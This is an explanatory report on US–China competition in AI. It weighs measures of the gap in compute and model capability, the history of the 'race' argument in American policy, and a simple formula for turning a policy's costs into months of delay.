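# Which AI policies change a country's competitive position and which only claim to

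## What it means for a country to be ahead in AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy consists of the laws, subsidies, trade rules and public programmes with which governments shape how companies build, sell and use AI systems. Much of the debate about it, especially in the United States, concerns competition with China. Officials and companies argue that a rival country will take the lead in AI unless the government adopts a particular measure, or unless it drops one. They make this claim, called the race argument, about measures as different as chip export bans, power plant permits, copyright exemptions and safety tests. Judging it requires some idea of what a lead in AI is, who holds one now and how large it is, and informed people disagree about all of this.

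### Whether countries compete at all

In *Competitiveness* (*Foreign Affairs*, 1994), the economist Paul Krugman rejected the idea that a nation is, in President Clinton's words, "like a big corporation competing in the global marketplace". A corporation goes out of business if it cannot pay its workers and suppliers, but a country does not, and it has no bottom line to show whether it is winning. Krugman argued that the trade balance does not show this either. Mexico ran large surpluses in the 1980s because foreigners had stopped lending to it, and deficits after 1990 because they had regained confidence. Coke's gain is usually Pepsi's loss, but industrial countries are each other's main customers and suppliers, so growth in Europe is more likely to help Americans than to hurt them.

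He also checked the idea against American data. If foreign competition were holding down living standards, Americans' purchasing power should have grown more slowly than their output, because their exports would buy fewer imports. From 1959 to 1973, output per hour grew 1.85% a year and purchasing power per hour grew 1.87%. From 1973 to 1990, the figures were 0.73% and 0.65%. Growth in purchasing power slowed by 1.22 points, and slower productivity growth at home accounted for 1.12 of them.

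ITIF (2011), a Washington think tank that promotes innovation policy, called this view complacent. It warned that a country which denies being in a race may find ten million manufacturing jobs gone, and noted that the United States had come last of 40 countries and regions for improvement in innovation competitiveness over a decade. Krugman had already calculated that if trade pushed a million workers into jobs paying 30% less, the average American wage would fall by under 0.3%. With ten million workers the fall would be nearly 3%, which is no longer trivial, but only if trade caused every lost job. *The 'dangerous obsession' with cost competitiveness* makes a different argument, that policy-makers never understood "competitiveness" quite as Krugman assumed.

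Much of Krugman's case carries over to AI. An American firm that downloads a cheap Chinese model becomes more productive, even if an American AI company loses a sale. But Krugman made an exception for rivalry over status and power, which covers much of what people worry about with AI. In AI, "competitiveness" still has at least six meaningful senses. A country may have the best models, known as frontier models. It may have the most compute, the computing power used to train and run them. Its firms and offices may use AI more widely than those elsewhere, which is the sense closest to Krugman's productivity. Its companies may sell more AI abroad, its armed forces may make better use of it, and it may depend less on a rival for something essential.

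A country can do well in AI by one measure and badly by another. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to chip supply shocks. Yet the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, was China's DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The Chinese state owns the newspaper, but the ranking is public.

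### Chips, models and applications

It helps to divide AI into three layers, because most policies act on only one of them directly.

Chips and data centres are the bottom layer of AI. AI runs on specialised processors, many designed by the American company Nvidia. Operators install thousands of them in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. With more processors, a developer can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users.

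An AI model is a program that acquires its abilities by training on enormous amounts of text, code and other data. Its parameters, or weights, store the result of that training. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access. Several Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers can also cheaply copy part of a stronger model's ability by training their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation.

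Applications are the products that people use, such as coding assistants, customer service systems or software that sorts medical images. Their success depends heavily on whether hospitals, banks and factories change how they work. A country can have excellent applications that run on another country's models, but this makes it somewhat dependent on that country.

### A finish line or an ordinary rivalry

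An "AI race" can mean either of two different contests, which the blogger Scott Alexander separates in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Nobody "won" electricity, cars or computers in a way that mattered for long. Some inventors got rich and their home towns prospered for a while, but every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not, and a brief American monopoly was enough to end a war. Alexander compares AI to the stealth bomber, since a country two years behind has slightly worse AI rather than none.

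Alexander allows one case in which the AI race would have a finish line. If AI could improve its own intelligence in a tight loop, a country six months behind could find overnight that its rival was several generations of technology ahead. He doubts this is likely while computing power is the bottleneck, and adds that anyone who does expect it should worry above all about alignment, meaning whether such a system would still do what its makers want. He thinks many people are inconsistent, treating AI as ordinary when they discuss its dangers but as decisive when they discuss China.

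There is a case for taking the race seriously even without an overnight leap. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) starts from a trend in software engineering. The length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a human would need, doubles about every four months. If a model can do a day's work today, models in two years would complete tasks 64 times as long, or about three months' work, and models in three years would complete tasks 512 times as long, or about two working years' worth. Whoever controls superhuman programmers, scaling01 argues, has a gigantic strategic advantage. The crux is whether that advantage lasts. If AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, a lead of months could grow into years. If followers can copy, distil or learn from what the leader has shown to be possible,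 the advantage fades as it did with cars.

People who hold these different views will favour different policies. Someone who expects a finish line within a few years will favour measures that work quickly, such as fast permits for data centres. They will value holding the rival back, through export controls, protection of weights against theft and barriers to distillation, as much as speeding up at home. They will see almost no value in a school reform that takes fifteen years to show results, and may find even a two-month delay unacceptable. They also have the strongest reason to fund alignment research, because finishing first brings no advantage if the system cannot be controlled.

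Someone who expects an ordinary rivalry will prioritize researchers, electricity, public science and wide adoption, and will let firms buy foreign technology where it is cheaper and safe. A safety test that causes a few weeks' delay then matters little. Export controls become harder to justify on economic grounds, though a government may still want them for military reasons. Depending less on a single foreign supplier has some value in either case.

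### How much computing power each country has

The widest American lead is in compute. According to estimates that Epoch AI published on 27 October 2026, which draw on customs records, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. US export controls, which forbid or license the sale of advanced chips, account for part of that difference.

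Other counts give China somewhat more. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, puts China's share at about an eighth of the world's total by adding smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. It used a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the rated performance of one Nvidia H100 chip, so China's share would be some 2.5 million. Smuggling is the least certain part. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute China had.

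Some of the disagreement comes from how computing capacity is counted. A count by location assigns a data centre in Malaysia to Malaysia, whoever rents it, while a count by owner may assign it to an American cloud company. Epoch AI also keeps a tally by owner, which excludes smuggled chips. None of these choices comes close to closing the gap. The difference is even larger between single sites. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

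RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones during 2025. It advised Washington not to panic, because total compute would matter more for economic change and security than how the two countries' best models compared. The forecast was premature on the broader tests. The argument about compute has held up better, since compute determines how many copies of a model a country can run at once. A country with a million fast chips can put far more AI workers on a problem than one with the same model and a tenth of the chips.

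The difference in models is surprisingly small given the difference in compute. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Developers with little compute can make up part of the difference by using it more efficiently, and followers also know which approaches have already worked.

### How far apart the models are

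Most researchers state the gap between American and Chinese models as the number of months since the best American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. Epoch AI measures this gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of that index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The average seems to cover the period up to about the end of 2025.

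A few months later, the US government ran its own test. In April 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and reported that it lagged the frontier by about eight months (CAISI 2026). CAISI used a method from school examinations. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI fitted θ and δ to the results of many models on many tasks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro's estimated ability matched that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

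On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 looked about as good as American models two months old. But the company's technical paper put the lag at three to six months, as a Council on Foreign Relations commentary pointed out, and the commentary's author suspected that the true gap might be widening. The estimates differ depending on the tests and on who interprets them. CAISI's estimate of eight months deserves the most weight because the agency chose its tests before it saw the results, included two that developers could not have trained on, and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores.

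Other estimates express the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model leading the best Chinese one by 2.7% as of March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the preceding year, as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

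### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model. A day later Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead*. The article cited results from Arena, a company that ranks models, in which K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. In the general text ranking, K3 placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less.

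scaling01 measured the same model on two scales. On the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which leans towards everyday coding and agent tasks, K3 was about 1.5 months behind. On Epoch AI's index, for which scaling01 computed a provisional score, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks had no long documents, hacking, biology or serious mathematics, and when Epoch AI ran K3 on hard mathematics problems it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months its senior.

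Two government institutes, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI, tested K3 on hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which a model must turn a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser into a working attack. The strongest American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. These results are more relevant to military competitiveness than website design is, though the institutes called them preliminary and used few tests.

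The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, NDTV reported. A report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, put the gap at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By these figures, the lag shrank in 2026 but did not disappear.

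### Estimates from the autumn, and why they conflict

By October the reported gap had shrunk to about 3%, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence figure that China Daily published after DeepSeek's September release. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that the gap had shrunk from two or three years to two or three months since DeepSeek's breakthrough. His starting point sounds too high, because Epoch AI found no gap longer than 14 months since 2023. On 26 October the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's index, three points below the best American model, and that DeepSeek ranked second on the firm's hacking ranking.

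A month later, two articles suggested that the gap could widen. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the companies, who said that Z.ai had missed its November date for a new flagship model, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. They also said that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost its access to computing power overseas. The next day, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a possible lag of up to nine months. That is a warning about the future, so it does not contradict a small gap measured in October.

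Several other differences explain why the numbers refuse to agree. One is the unit. A percentage compares scores on a scale that stops at 100, and once both models solve nearly every task the scores bunch together however far apart the models are. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show the effect, here as the share of tasks that each model solved:

| Test | GPT-5.5 (US) | Claude Opus 4.6 (US) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) |
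|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025, contest mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles, not public | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench, rewriting software, not public | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |

On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about twelve times V4's. A leaderboard that used only the first two rows would show a gap of a few points.

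The choice of tests matters as much as the unit. Developers can train towards well-known public benchmarks, and Chinese models tend to do worse on unpublished ones. Most tests also don't measure how much computation a model uses per answer.

A third reason estimates conflict is that some look backward in time and others look forward. A backward-looking gap is the age of the American model that the Chinese one now equals. A forward-looking gap is the time China will need to reach today's best American model, and it is usually longer when the leader is speeding up. Looking back from K3, scaling01 found a gap of about five months. Looking forward, it projected that Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, until March 2027, 11 months after its release. Neither measure counts models that companies hold back entirely.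 In July, scaling01 suspected that K3 looked so close partly because American companies were withholding stronger systems, which would make every published estimate of the lead too low.

Policymakers also need to know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, a question tilmanr and Schaeffer raised on 1 December 2026 in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. China's AI ability comes partly from its own chips, researchers and data, and partly from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. If the American share is large, Chinese developers could not keep their pace while American companies paused, and a government could widen the lead by cutting off those channels. If it is small, American companies with a seven-month lead could pause for about seven months before Chinese developers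 caught up. scaling01 found only an indirect sign of how much distillation contributes, a faster pace of measured progress at Chinese labs since the autumn of 2025, and did not think it a good estimate.

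## How the race with China became an argument for domestic policy

The race argument is older than these measurements of the lead. It took hold in the United States after July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for AI up to 2030. The plan, translated by DigiChina as *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), aims for China to match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and be the main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

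The State Council did describe AI as a contest, calling it "a new focus of international competition" and seeking a "first-mover advantage" for China. It also admitted that China lacked high-end chips and original theory, hoped AI would help with an ageing population and poor public services, and promised AI laws and safety assessments by 2025. Americans mostly remembered the date 2030, and eight years later OpenAI (2025) was still warning the White House of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

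Companies soon began citing China in their arguments with regulators. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate in April 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him which new laws would help. According to the U.S. Senate transcript, Zuckerberg wanted simpler privacy notices, full control for users and special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition. He added that American companies must still be able to innovate in those features, "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

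Critics tend to remember only Zuckerberg's warning. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) summarizes his testimony as a claim that consent requirements create the risk of falling behind, although he had just proposed one. A press photographer captured his notes for the hearing, which were blunter about antitrust: "break up strengthens Chinese companies."

### Public money, then chips

While Zuckerberg wanted the government to do less, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) wanted it to do much more. Congress created the commission in 2018, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that the gap with China was "closing quickly" and that China had a reasonable chance of overtaking the United States within a decade. It asked for federal spending on AI research outside defence to reach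 $32 billion a year by 2026 (Defense One, 2021). It also wanted three times as many national AI research institutes and a commitment to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips, according to the summary *Final Report presents the NSCAI's strategy for winning the artificial intelligence era* (2021).

In its chapter on China, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, NSCAI proposed a White House technology council under the vice president and a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing. It also warned that cutting all ties with Chinese research would hurt Americans.

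Schmidt continued the work in a private group, the Special Competitive Studies Project. When its first report came out, Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, told reporters that technology was "a competition that we simply must win", C4ISRNET (2022) reported. Defence companies made a similar case for military spending. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* in the AI policy publication Transformer.

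The Biden administration then made chips the centre of its policy. The idea that compute is a chokepoint came partly from researchers who worried about anyone misusing AI. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay against the policy, that worry narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022. In October 2022 the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

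A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and officials began to worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Some expected AGI to arrive soon and suddenly, and to give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. They did not treat domestic safety rules as a handicap in the race with China, and President Biden called for both safeguards and American leadership in his farewell address in January 2025.

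Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, the same day DeepSeek released its R1 model. In July 2025 his administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, whose introduction begins: "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." Officials used this race to justify proposals to remove regulatory barriers, speed up permits for data centres, discourage state AI laws, buy more AI for the government and export American systems.

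By then several officials doubted that AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction". The new administration still spoke of a race, but its goal was now market share. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, said winning meant that the world "runs on the American technology stack".

### What OpenAI asked for

The administration had invited comments on the plan in February 2025. OpenAI answered on 13 March with 15 pages under the name of Christopher Lehane, its head of global affairs. The requests come under five headings:

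| Heading | Main requests | Where China comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | One federal contact point for AI companies, with voluntary testing and shared threat intelligence. In return, liability protection and relief from state laws on frontier model security | State laws bind American companies more easily than Chinese ones |
| Export controls | Keep the three tiers of countries in a Biden-era chip rule, but move more countries into the top tier and lift their limits. Keep strict controls on China and seek a worldwide ban on Huawei chips | Other countries should build on American systems, not Chinese ones |
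| Copyright | Keep training on copyrighted works legal, resist stricter foreign rules and open more government data | Chinese developers will use the works anyway |
| Infrastructure | Tax credits, loans and purchase guarantees. A national law for power lines and pipelines, zones with lighter environmental review, priority orders for turbines and transformers, and training for electricians and other workers | Money that finds no American projects will go to ones that China backs |
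| Government adoption | Faster security approval of AI tools, temporary waivers, quicker clearances for AI companies and custom models for classified work | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration and army |

Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's proposals and says China is used to justify every one. That is true of the five headings but not of every request under them. OpenAI did not use China to justify asking Congress to let families spend education savings on training for electricians, or asking agencies to digitise paper records. Some requests would make sense without competition from China. One is faster federal security approval for cloud software, which OpenAI says takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the commercial sector.

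Other proposals suited OpenAI. One suggested criterion for faster approval was having a model in the top 20 of a recognised ranking, which would have shut out most small suppliers. But Lehane also suggested that governments require AI companies to give public universities meaningful amounts of compute, which would have cost OpenAI something.

OpenAI's arguments also vary in quality. The one about state laws at least has a mechanism, since a state can fine a company in San Francisco more easily than one in Hangzhou. OpenAI gave no evidence that investors' money would otherwise flow to Chinese-backed projects. Its largest claim was that without legal access to copyrighted works "the race for AI is effectively over". It did not estimate how much any of its requests would change the US lead.

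### What has to be true

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines the version of the race argument that governments and companies use against safety rules. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks its three premises are false: that a lead gained by speed lasts, that regulation slows developers noticeably, and that the speed does more for security than the safeguards given up.

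Google told the White House in 2025 that the right policies would ensure "that America's lead endures". Supporters of this view have solid reasons to expect a lasting lead. An OpenAI analysis put the cost of a single five-gigawatt data centre at $100 billion, which few rivals can match. Export controls keep the best chips out of China, and customers that have built AI into their software are slow to change supplier. If the race does have a finish line, even a small lead may be enough.

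Abiri responds with evidence that American and Chinese models are converging. On the Arena ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The price of a given level of ability fell 280-fold in about two years. OpenAI's submission gives a similar figure, a tenfold fall every 12 months, which fits poorly with the company's alarm about losing. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's money can run last year's best model at the scale the leader could afford last year.

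However, percentage gaps of this kind exaggerate the convergence, and the gap measured in months has never closed. Each American advance gives only a short lead, but American companies keep making new advances. Faster American development would lengthen the lead only if it did not also speed up the followers, who learn from whatever the leader releases.

The premise that regulation slows AI companies down has the most vocal supporters. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Sacks said that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Supporters reason that start-ups lack the money to comply, that a review lasting months matters when the leaders are months apart, and that founders can leave. In a survey by the industry group Tech Nation,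 43% of British founders were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Abiri concedes that bad rules do harm. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act raised American banks' costs by over $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most.

He replies that good rules can make companies faster. Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision and cut the time to authorisation by 40%. The median American review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a 1992 law let the regulator charge drug companies for reviews and later reforms sped up the process. China has rules too. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it.

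These examples prove less than Abiri needs. The British and American cases compare a good procedure with a worse one, but the race argument is about having none. A 9.9-month review would also last longer than the average American lead. Baidu's delay refutes the idea that Chinese companies work without rules, but it also shows that requiring approval before release can hold up a product for half a year. Most leading Chinese models later passed the same process within weeks, once the paperwork was standard, so the delay depends a great deal on how officials run the procedure.

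Security is another part of the argument. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski argued in 1968 that peace is more likely when one side is much stronger, because the strong side doesn't need to fight and the weak side would be foolish to. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar argument about AI to a Senate committee in 2023. He warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" from AI within two to three years, but opposed an American pause because it would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". His is the strongest statement of the premise because he fully accepts the dangers.

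Abiri answers that many of the dangers come from a country's own models, whichever country is ahead. He expects cyberattacks and mass disinformation first, then help with biological weapons, and in the long run systems that nobody controls. But the short lag that weakens the case for a durable lead also weakens part of his answer. If a Chinese open-weight model can do the same harm seven months later, an American rule against misuse delays that harm by only seven months. Safeguards against accidents inside American companies, or against the theft of their models, remain useful whatever China does.

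A case for dropping a safety rule needs all three premises, and their effects multiply. Suppose that a testing rule delays developers by two months and that copying by rivals eliminates half of any extra lead. Dropping the rule then adds one month, which justifies giving up the tests only if a finish line is close. Subsidies and chip bans remove no safeguard, so their supporters have to show only that these policies change the lead, that the change lasts and that it is worth the cost.

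### The same rival, opposite policies

People who agree that China must not win can want opposite policies. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 to keep strict export controls on chips. Its co-founder Jack Clark said that with unlimited compute DeepSeek "might become a closer competitor". Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Sacks agrees with Nvidia that Chinese AI should run on American chips, because otherwise China has more reason to build its own. Anthropic wants to keep China from reaching powerful AI first, while Nvidia and Sacks want to keep it from supplying the world's AI technology.

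Antitrust produced the same split in 2021. The lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, attacked four competition bills as threats to national security. That July, Biden wrote in his order on competition that the answer to foreign monopolies was "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization". Even Schmidt's commission had called the concentration of the AI industry a threat to American competitiveness.

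### Whether China is racing towards AGI

Several China specialists doubt that China is racing to build AGI. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that most of Beijing's influential advisers do not think AGI is imminent, and that the country's leaders have not made AGI a national target. The two also see no sign of a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. Beijing's main programme, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry and public services.

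Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that the Chinese Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals within five years. The government has made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, which a state push for AGI would need. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes Chinese developers as racing on "efficiency, adoption, and physical integration", the last of which includes robots. The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only as something to explore.

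Those who disagree point out that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, doesn't need a national target to do so, and neither did OpenAI or Anthropic. A lack of money is a stronger reason than a lack of motive to doubt that China is racing to AGI. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

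Beijing can also change course quickly. After years of leniency, it cracked down on its internet giants, including Alibaba and Tencent. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that it used the crackdown to push them towards core technologies such as AI. In 2023 regulators removed a licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI before finalising them. As early as 2018, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". Abiri, who thinks the race is harmful, notes that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so the lack of a visible crash programme is weaker evidence that none exists than it would be in Washington.

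On the public record up to the spring of 2026, Sheehan, Chan and Ó hÉigeartaigh have the stronger case about what the Chinese state has been doing. The American lead may still be at risk, because Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier without a crash programme. Beijing's aims matter more for other questions, such as whether it would accept joint limits on dangerous systems and whether American talk of a race for dominance might persuade it to start one. When the Action Plan appeared, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

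### Belief, interest and money

Some people who use the race argument profit from it. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money. One official concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch. Scale AI won a Pentagon contract worth $249 million in 2022, and its chief executive later bought a full-page newspaper advertisement urging Trump to win "the AI War". The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake, then launched a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and now manages over $1.5 billion. He may be an opportunist, or he may be investing according to his beliefs.

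Most people in this debate hold views that suit their employers, so it is hard to tell from outside whether those views come from interest or belief. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, and Anthropic's models compete with Chinese ones that need those chips. In 2017 Amodei warned that a race between the two countries could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", and he now wants democracies to win it. The Cairo Review finds this inconsistent, but a person may oppose a race and still want to win once it has begun.

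The critics have backers too. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. As the article discloses, the same foundation funded RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose people helped shape Biden's chip controls. It also once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The foundation has funded both efforts to contain China and one of the sharper attacks on the thinking behind them.

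The critics are also fewer than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper that the Transformer article draws on, and Abiri relies on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work for his account of Baidu's delay. Abiri teaches at a Chinese state university, which may matter to readers weighing his views on American regulation, but his figures on drug reviews and Arena scores come from public sources.

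## How to tell whether a policy changes the lead

Abiri's three premises apply to proposals to drop safety rules. The sections that follow ask five questions about each policy, so that the test also covers subsidies and chip bans. The questions are this report's own, not an established method. They cover only a policy's effect on the lead, not whether the policy is worthwhile overall. The examples are invented.

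1. Does the policy act on something scarce? A government pays a tenth of the price of AI chips, but every new data centre waits two years for a power line. Operators have nowhere to plug in more chips, so the subsidy raises profits and adds no compute. The same money spent on power lines would add some.

2. Does it affect one country more than its rivals? A country requires every chatbot sold to its citizens to pass a child safety test. Foreign sellers must pass it too, so domestic ones lose no ground at home. If the country instead taxes training runs on its territory, a rival that trains elsewhere pays nothing.

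3. How many months is it worth? A government gives $300 million to a developer that was about to spend $6 billion on compute for a training run. The developer can now afford 5% more. At the recent pace of growth, it would have reached that amount 11 days later anyway.

4. Does the effect last once rivals copy, substitute or retaliate? A country bans exports of a coolant that data centres need. The rival's chemical firms take a year to make their own, so the ban works for a year at most. If the rival responds by withholding magnets, the ban may do more harm at home than abroad.

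5. Would it have happened without the policy? A minister opens a data centre that a tax credit helped to pay for. If the company had ordered its turbines before anyone proposed the credit, the credit added nothing. If the credit brought the opening forward by three months, it deserves credit for three months of one data centre.

A policy has to do reasonably well on all five questions. A ban that would otherwise delay a rival by a year achieves very little if the rival can rent the same chips in a third country. The third question is mostly arithmetic. The last is usually the hardest, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy.

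### Turning costs into time

People usually state the cost of a policy in money and the lead in months. The growth of compute connects the two. Suppose that the compute behind the best models grows by a factor g every year. A policy raises the cost of training by a share c, so that c is 0.1 for a 10% increase. A developer with a fixed budget can then buy only 1/(1 + c) of the compute it had planned. Growth makes up the loss after d years, where g to the power d equals 1 + c. Taking logarithms gives

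d = ln(1 + c) / ln(g)

If one country has R times as much compute as another, and both multiply their compute by g each year, the first is ahead by ln(R)/ln(g) years.

If g = 4, a 1% cost increase delays the developer by 0.00995/1.386 years, or about 2.6 days, and a 10% increase delays it by about 25 days. If the ratio between two countries falls from 10:1 to 2:1, that fivefold drop shortens the lead by ln(5)/ln(4) years, or about 14 months.

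Recent growth has been a little faster than that. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows more slowly, by a factor of 2.5 a year.

| Change | g = 2.5 | g = 4 | g = 5 |
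|---|---|---|---|
| Training costs 1% more | 4 days | 2.6 days | 2.3 days |
| Training costs 10% more | 38 days | 25 days | 22 days |
| Compute ratio falls from 10:1 to 2:1 | 21 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| Lead predicted from a ratio of 10:1 | 30 months | 20 months | 17 months |

When growth slows, a developer needs longer to make up any loss. There are two reasons to expect slower growth. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, partly by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI points out that once the top companies hold most of that supply, they can grow only about as fast as chip production. Developers have also been lengthening their training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and Epoch AI expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. Once runs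 stop getting longer, a g of 5 would fall to about 3.6.

The 1% and the fall from 10:1 to 2:1 both come from Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. It estimated that the testing rules then under discussion would add about 1% to the cost of training. It compared this with the sale of advanced Nvidia chips to China, which the Institute for Progress, a think tank, projected would cut the American compute advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. With g at 5, the tests would set the US back about two days and the chip sales a year. Whatever the value of g, a fivefold loss of compute causes about 160 times as much delay as a 1% increase in costs, because both delays are calculated with the same divisor.

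With g at 5, a rule that affects only cost would have to make training 60% more expensive to delay American developers by three and a half months, which is half the average lead. Ten rules that each add 1% to the cost would delay them by about 23 days. If a developer can raise its budget by 1% to cover one of these rules, it loses money but no time.

### Comparing the formula with the measured lag

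According to the formula, a country with ten times the compute should be 17 months ahead, or 20 if g is 4. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Epoch AI's newer count of world compute implies a ratio closer to seven to one, but the formula still predicts a lead of about 15 months.

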